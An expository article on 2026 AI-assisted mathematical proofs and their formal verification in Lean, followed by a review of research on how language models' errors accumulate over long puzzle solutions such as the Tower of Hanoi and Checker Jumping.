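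This was a large jump on a problem that specialists had failed to solve for 47 years. According to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), nobody had previously proved a bound for the permanent that grew faster than about n² log n. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, quotes Tom Gur of Cambridge, who said the advance went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. The two proofs share some ideas and differ at key steps. They appeared within four hours of each other, which suggests that models of that generation had become able to solve the problem, rather than that one of them got lucky. The shared ideas may come from the same published work, which both models would have read.

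According to Anthropic's short account, reported by Faisal (2026) in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, an internal research version of Claude discovered the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI's Lean version is about 440,000 lines long, according to 凤凰网.

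### The Riemann hypothesis

Three days earlier, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and a smooth formula known since the nineteenth century overestimates this by about 130. The hypothesis implies that, for primes up to any given number, the error never grows much faster than that number's square root, which is 1,000 for a million.

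Few people expected a proof so soon. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. In March Tao had also said that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new link between unconnected areas. He would not have made either remark if a solution had already been in the literature. An Italian mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been writing his own proof without AI, but his manuscript was unfinished. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as a distinct approach.

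Alpöge, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says he chose the approach, combining two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and found the right analogue for the full problem. He says Claude far outpaced him from there.

The proof is based on an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked with polynomials over finite number systems, where an analogue of the hypothesis was already known to be true. To put an upper bound on the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. So if the degree is 1,050 and each solution is a tenfold zero, there can be at most 105 solutions.

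Repeated zeros depend on derivatives, which whole numbers don't have, so Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry a function from one highly symmetric setting to another. Each link in the chain imitates one repetition of a zero. Alpöge singles out Claude's proposal that the chain should have √X links to count primes up to X, or 1,000 links for primes up to a million. If Alpöge's account is right, Claude could not have taken this choice from an existing proof.

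The proof did build on earlier work, however. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method, and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Anthropic had also asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in an earlier project. That attempt failed but produced a new partial result. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined how the partial result related to earlier work, and Anthropic described it as an example of AI extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. Mathematicians also work out proofs from existing ideas, so the model's reliance on the literature is no reason to call the result recall.

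### How the proof was checked

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. The written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed it in about a day:

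1. They confirmed that the formal statement is the right one. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two separate tools compared the theorem that the code proves with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. Lean's own kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

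The third step rules out a mistranslated statement, because Mathlib's version existed before the proof and its writers had no reason to make it convenient. The fourth step guards against a mistake in Lean itself. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is consistent.

虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证。* (2026) reports that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code contains no placeholder for a missing step. Claude wrote one of the checkers, which would be a concern if the verification depended on it alone, but the official kernel and the independent checkers gave the same result.

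The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no mathematician could be certain the proof was correct and that nobody could claim to understand it. The checks answered the first objection within a day. The second matters for recall because only someone who understands the proof can say which of its ideas are new. Confirming every step with a program doesn't show which steps were borrowed.

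### One chain of thought or many?

These proofs rule out the simplest form of recall, in which the model repeats a finished solution. They are much weaker evidence about long chains of thought, because a Lean file contains the finished argument but not the search for it. The same file could come from one long reasoning trace, a thousand failed attempts and one success, or a team of agents working for weeks.

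Some of the work clearly involved many traces. If a line of Lean takes about ten tokens, the Riemann proof is about 170 million tokens long, roughly a hundred times as long as the longest attempts that Hasan and colleagues allowed on olympiad proofs. No model writes that much in one trace, so the model has to divide the proof into lemmas, store them in files and use them later without rereading their proofs.

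Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how, in September, Claude translated into Lean a proof of the theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s. Working largely on its own, Claude produced 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. That is almost 14 lines a second, not counting discarded drafts. At ten tokens a line, this is probably too fast for one copy of a large model, so several must have been working at once. Because the proof was already known, the project shows that Claude can fill in an enormous number of details, but it doesn't show that Claude can discover the main idea.

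| Result | Proof known beforehand? | What people contributed | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September 2026 | Yes | An Anthropic researcher set the task | 13 million |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | No | Alpöge chose the approach and worked with Claude | 17 million |
| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic), November 2026 | No | Researchers improved the presentation | 73,000 |

In a contest, a model has to solve a problem in one attempt or choose well among several. In Lean, it can make as many attempts as its computing budget allows, because the formal checker reliably identifies a correct proof. A model that would almost always fail on a single attempt can therefore still prove a theorem. The 2026 results show what models can achieve with heavy computation, but they provide little evidence of how reliably the models reason.

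The choice of problems adds to the uncertainty. OpenAI's release in October contained 372 results by Aaronson's count and 706 by Williams's. Calculating a success rate from either number would require knowing how many problems the models attempted. Companies announce the problems their models solve, and the same list could come from models that solved half of what they tried or one problem in a thousand.

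Long chains of thought must have played some part, because a single pass through a transformer's layers can't carry out an argument of this length. Alpöge also describes the model proposing ideas during a long exchange, which is hard to explain by repeated attempts alone. Finding out how much the chains, the number of attempts, Lean's feedback and the mathematician's direction each contributed would require a company to publish its failed attempts, or to give the same model the same problem with one of these factors removed.

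## Long procedures and the errors that build up in them

A Lean proof can run to millions of lines because Lean's checker rejects every faulty step and the model can try again. Without a checker, one unnoticed mistake can spoil everything that follows. Researchers study how these errors build up using puzzles with rules that fit in a paragraph and solutions that take hundreds of moves.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

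If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes L moves without an error with probability p^L. The shortest solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, so a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would complete it without an error about 36% of the time (0.999^1,023).

| Disks | Moves | Full run correct at 99.9% per move (%) | Full run correct at 99.99% per move (%) |
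|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97 | 99.7 |
| 8 | 255 | 77 | 97 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36 | 90 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2 | 66 |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | 4 |

In the third column, the success rate falls from 77% to 2% when four disks are added, although the model is equally accurate on every move. A model that makes a tenth as many errors per move can handle only about three more disks before its success rate falls in the same way.

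### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles of adjustable size:

- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other in a row with one gap between them. They swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
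- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

The study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move. A solution didn't have to be the shortest, but one illegal move made the attempt a failure.

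On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found a solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models were clearly ahead. On large ones both kinds scored zero, starting at about eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi. The reasoning models wrote less as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, although they had plenty of tokens left.

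When Shojaee and colleagues put the recursive algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. They concluded that the models struggle both to find a procedure and to carry it out. They got the same result on Checker Jumping, but the algorithm they supplied there was a search that tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends. Following it by hand means exploring many wrong paths, so that result is much weaker evidence that models struggle to carry out instructions.

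The models' first mistakes also came at unexpected points. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. It almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed around the fourth crossing of a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. The researchers suspect that the models saw little of River Crossing in training because the web contains few worked examples of it.

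### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he credits mostly to Claude Opus, objected that the tests measured something other than reasoning. His strongest point was that Apple's researchers had included unsolvable cases of River Crossing and counted them as failures. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The researchers have since restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs, and they point out that most of the failures began at three pairs.

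His argument about output length is weaker. At about 10 tokens a move, a solution takes some 41,000 tokens with 12 disks and 82,000 with 13, so a puzzle needs at least 13 disks to exceed the 64,000-token limit. The models failed at around eight disks, where listing the moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. (An earlier version of the reply put the limit at about seven disks because he mistakenly assumed that models rewrite the whole list after every move.) Lawsen now argues that models choose to stop early, and he quotes one that said it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. This surely accounts for some failures, but it doesn't explain why, with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

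Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give a reliable rate. This shows that the models know the algorithm, which is unsurprising because it is a standard exercise in programming courses. Running the program is the better method for a user who needs the moves, but Shojaee and colleagues can fairly reply that writing it doesn't show whether a model can follow the steps itself.

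### Splitting the puzzle into stages

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested whether models do better on the Tower of Hanoi when they don't have to write long outputs. Each prompt asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a small, fixed number of moves, starting from the position it had already reached. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks. Most of these runs contained no illegal moves, but the copies moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

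Gemini did well on River Crossing once the researchers used only solvable cases. It solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, two pairs repeatedly cross and one pair rows back until everyone is over, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. No actor is ever separated from their agent, so the model has almost nothing to keep track of. Five pairs with a boat for three take far fewer crossings, but very few sequences work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model.

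Keeping track of the position is another possible difficulty. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) removed it from the Tower of Hanoi by having software carry out each move, refuse illegal ones and report the new position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 failed at smaller puzzle sizes than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They kept returning to earlier positions, where they often repeated what they had done before, although the prompt contained the full history. The researchers ran each test only once, so the exact sizes at which the models failed are uncertain.

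### Why independent errors are too simple

Models released later show the same kind of decline. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy was high at small sizes and then dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%. The researchers had predicted that a model with a real algorithm would get worse gradually, while one that relies on pattern matching would collapse. This test doesn't work for the Tower of Hanoi. As the first table shows, a model that follows the right algorithm with a small, constant error rate also collapses within a few disks, because each disk doubles the number of moves.

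But a constant error rate doesn't fit the details either, because Claude made more mistakes per move in long runs than in short ones. With a constant rate, the first mistake would come at about the same move for every puzzle size, but Claude's came earlier with twelve disks than with ten. And if Claude's first mistake came after about 100 moves on average, its error rate would be about 1% per move. At that rate, it would complete the 31 moves needed for five disks only 73% of the time, but it solved that puzzle almost every time.

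Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling causes the failures by having R1 always write its most probable token. R1 then solved no eight-disk puzzles, whereas with ordinary sampling it had solved 18.2% of them and none with nine disks. So unlucky token draws aren't the main cause. The test doesn't show whether the probabilities themselves become less accurate as the text gets longer.

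### Noise that accumulates

Raju and Netrapalli built a mathematical model of that possibility. Theorems about chains of thought guarantee that some weights would carry out such procedures perfectly, and the two researchers assume that a trained model behaves like a slightly inaccurate copy of such an ideal one. Their derivation has four steps:

1. Before it writes a token, the model computes a list of numbers that determines which token comes next. The difference from the ideal model's list is the error.
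2. The model writes a wrong token when the size of this error exceeds a threshold τ.
3. The largest error in a run has q independent components, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Roughly, q is the number of plausible wrong tokens.
4. The standard deviation of each component is σc, so it grows in proportion to the length c of the task.

The last step depends on how attention works. If attention picks up a little from each irrelevant token, the total error grows with the length of the text. The text in these tasks repeats a few symbols, such as digits, so the small errors tend to add up instead of cancelling out.

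The chance that the error stays below the threshold throughout the run is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2), with r = qσ²/τ².

Γ is the gamma function, an integral that extends factorials to fractions, and γ is the same integral cut off at its second argument. The two adjustable numbers are q and the noise rate r. At the length c = 1/√r, the average squared error equals τ², and accuracy is about 60% when q is around 3. On the Tower of Hanoi, this length was about 115 moves for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 62 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34 for R1.

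The next table uses the values for Gemini 2.5 Pro, q = 3.0 and r = 0.000075. For comparison, the last column is calculated with independent errors at the rate that gives the same accuracy at 100 moves.

| Moves | Accumulating noise (%) | Independent errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9 | 86 |
| 100 | 74 | 74 |
| 200 | 20 | 55 |
| 400 | 3 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 5 |

When noise accumulates, the model is almost perfect up to a certain length and then gets worse quickly. For very long tasks, accuracy is proportional to c^(−q), so with q = 3, doubling the length divides accuracy by eight.

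#### The eight tasks

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of multiplications and additions, a dynamic programming problem, the Tower of Hanoi, ordinary addition, addition by a prescribed method, binary addition, and multiplying a long number by 7,869.

Their version of the Tower of Hanoi always had ten disks, and the models had to write the first c moves. The researchers shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't help, and they supplied a rule for finding each move from its number. Move 6, for example, is 110 in binary. The rightmost 1 is in the second place from the right, so the second-smallest disk moves. Every disk visits the pegs in a fixed order, so the model doesn't have to plan. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, in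 line with the formula.

The formula fitted most of the 24 model-task combinations well, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. The researchers suspect the model switched between methods. When they made it follow one method, splitting the numbers into digits and carrying step by step, the results fitted the formula. The formula also overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists.

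They conclude that these failures come from accumulated noise rather than a breakdown of reasoning. There is good evidence that accuracy declines in a regular way even when the model has the algorithm, but the evidence about the cause is weaker. An alternative version, in which the errors partly cancel out and so grow with the square root of the length, fitted equally well on average. The researchers preferred their own version because they could interpret its values of q as a number of wrong tokens. But for Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition by the prescribed method, q was 0.56, which has no obvious meaning as a number of tokens.

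A better test of the explanation that the model confuses similar tokens is whether labelling each one helps. The researchers told Flash to turn the numbers into polynomials before multiplying, so that a power of x marked each digit's place. The length at which Flash got about 60% right rose from roughly 7 digits to 16, compared with 11 for Pro with the plain prompt.

### One move per call

If errors build up as the text gets longer, a model should do better when it starts afresh for each move. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) compared ways of doing this on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Their prompts always included a strategy for finding a correct move in any position, so the models only had to carry it out. In the simplest version, each call gave the model the current position without the earlier moves, and the model had to return one move and the resulting position. This generally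 worked better than having the model write the whole solution at once or restart whenever it chose to stop.

Voting can then remove random errors. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got any given move wrong at most 8% of the time. Suppose it is wrong 8% of the time on every move, always with the same wrong answer, and voting continues until one answer is five votes ahead. The wrong answer then wins about five times in a million, so the model gets all 4,095 moves for 12 disks right about 98% of the time. In 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a similar method to complete a million-step Tower of Hanoi without an error.

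In Checker Jumping, by contrast, the models got most positions right almost every time but failed on a few more often than not. Voting lowers accuracy on those positions, as it does whenever most attempts agree on a wrong answer. If 60% of attempts give the same wrong answer and the other 40% are right, the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of three only 23% of the time.

Most of these mistakes were simple. o4-mini chose the right move but left out one red checker when it copied a long row of them, and GPT-5.2 added a blue one. The hard positions varied from model to model. In the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, the mistakes were mostly wrong moves instead. This difference is consistent with models confusing identical tokens, although Pushkin and Abbé did not test whether numbering the checkers would help.

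Their own method, LEAD, uses a little more context at the difficult points:

1. The model proposes the next move several times. If all the proposals agree, LEAD accepts the move.
2. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the one before.
3. LEAD throws away any sequence that contradicts the moves already made.
4. The remaining sequences vote on the next move until one answer leads by three.

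Starting earlier helps because a model can find a position easier when it reaches it from earlier moves than when it starts there. In one puzzle, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. The table shows how often each method solved Checker Jumping.

| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | One call per move (%) | With voting (%) | LEAD (%) |
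|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
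| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved almost every puzzle with 16 checkers of each colour and none with 15. One bad position on the way is enough to stop the model, and whether it reaches one depends on the puzzle's exact size. Neither independent errors nor smoothly accumulating noise would produce this difference between sizes.

LEAD uses many tokens. With 17 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 used about 44 million tokens per solution, or roughly 135,000 per move, to carry out a strategy given in the prompt. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 and o4-mini at low reasoning effort, so the same models might need less help at higher settings.

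### Solving the steps but not the problem

Unlike these puzzles, which consist of many similar steps, a competition problem may have only a few, all different, and the difficulty can lie in combining them. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces OracleLadder, a test of how often this happens. For each problem, a stronger model wrote a list of intermediate steps with their answers. The model under test then attempted the problem with no help, with the list of steps, and with both the steps and their answers. It also attempted each step in isolation. It had eight attempts at every task, and one success was enough.

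The researchers tested six models on 354 problems. Each model failed 33% to 48% of the problems at every level of help, despite having solved all their intermediate steps separately. The researchers call this the composition gap, and it was the largest category of failure for every model. It includes some correct answers that the automatic checker couldn't read and some problems with wrong reference answers. Removing the cases that another AI model flagged as grading errors lowered the range to 24% to 37%.

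Even these lower figures need careful interpretation, because the intermediate steps leave out the last one, which turns the earlier results into the answer and would give it away. In some cases that last step may be the hardest, or the list may skip another necessary step. The researchers also picked 18 failures that they had judged genuine and gave a different 8-billion-parameter model the steps and answers. It solved 16 of them at least once in eight attempts. Five of the 18 had faulty reference answers.

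For example, on one of the problems, the second model solved both intermediate steps in all eight attempts, but it failed the full problem all eight times even when given both answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved the full problem in six of eight attempts with the same help.

The percentages also reflect how the researchers chose the problems. They kept only those that an 8-billion-parameter base model had failed eight times while solving every intermediate step at least once, so the set will contain many such failures, particularly for similar models. Three of the six models tested were that base model and two versions trained from it. The others were gpt-oss-20b, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. All six were smaller or older than the leading models of 2026, so the results don't show how often the leading models fail in this way.

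After reinforcement learning that rewarded only final answers, the base model solved 29.9% of the test's problems without help, up from 21.5%. The share it could solve with or without help rose less, from 42.9% to 48.0%. So part of the gain came from problems the model could already solve when given the steps. This fits the view that such training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable.

A list of steps was often useful in itself. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was retested on 38 AIME problems that it had failed. It solved 17 when given the right list, and 5 when given general advice about breaking down problems or a list for a different problem. Adding the answers to the steps did not help further, as the model then solved 15, so on these problems it mainly lacked a plan.

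### What each explanation predicts for larger sizes

The explanations differ in how accuracy should change as tasks grow and in what should help.

| Explanation | As the task gets larger | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Output limit | Unaffected, then sudden failure when the answer no longer fits | A shorter answer, such as a program |
| Independent errors | Steady decline, by the same factor for every added move | Voting on each move, but not restarting |
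| Accumulating noise | Almost perfect up to some length, then a fast decline | Restarting with a short context, or labelling similar tokens |
| Hard positions | Uneven, with some larger puzzles easier than smaller ones | Looking ahead, or using a different model |
| Composition gap | Depends on how many different results the solver has to combine, not on the number of moves | Training or hints aimed at the final combination |

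Restarting the model partway through best distinguishes the second explanation from the third. If errors are independent, dividing the 1,023 moves into short stretches does not change the success rate. If noise accumulates, the values for Gemini 2.5 Pro give a success rate of 0.2% in one run but about 98% in stretches of at most 50 moves, assuming the model works as well from the middle as from the start.

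Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve like this when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split the Tower of Hanoi into stages, which is evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation. But Gemini apparently had to work out for itself how to continue from each position, which is harder than continuing a pattern it has begun. Pushkin and Abbé supplied a rule for every position, and with it single moves were highly reliable. Together, the two results suggest that the models of 2025 made more errors as the text grew longer, and that they also didn't reliably apply the method from an unfamiliar starting point, a problem closer to a failure of systematic reasoning.

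Better models should raise all these limits, but the improvement will be easier to see on some puzzles than on others. A model that can carry out ten times as many moves can handle only about three more disks on the Tower of Hanoi, but about three times as many checkers on Checker Jumping. A small increase in the number of disks can therefore reflect a large improvement. Olympiad proofs depend less on getting every step right the first time, because a model can reread a proof and repair a faulty step, and longer attempts often help it do so.
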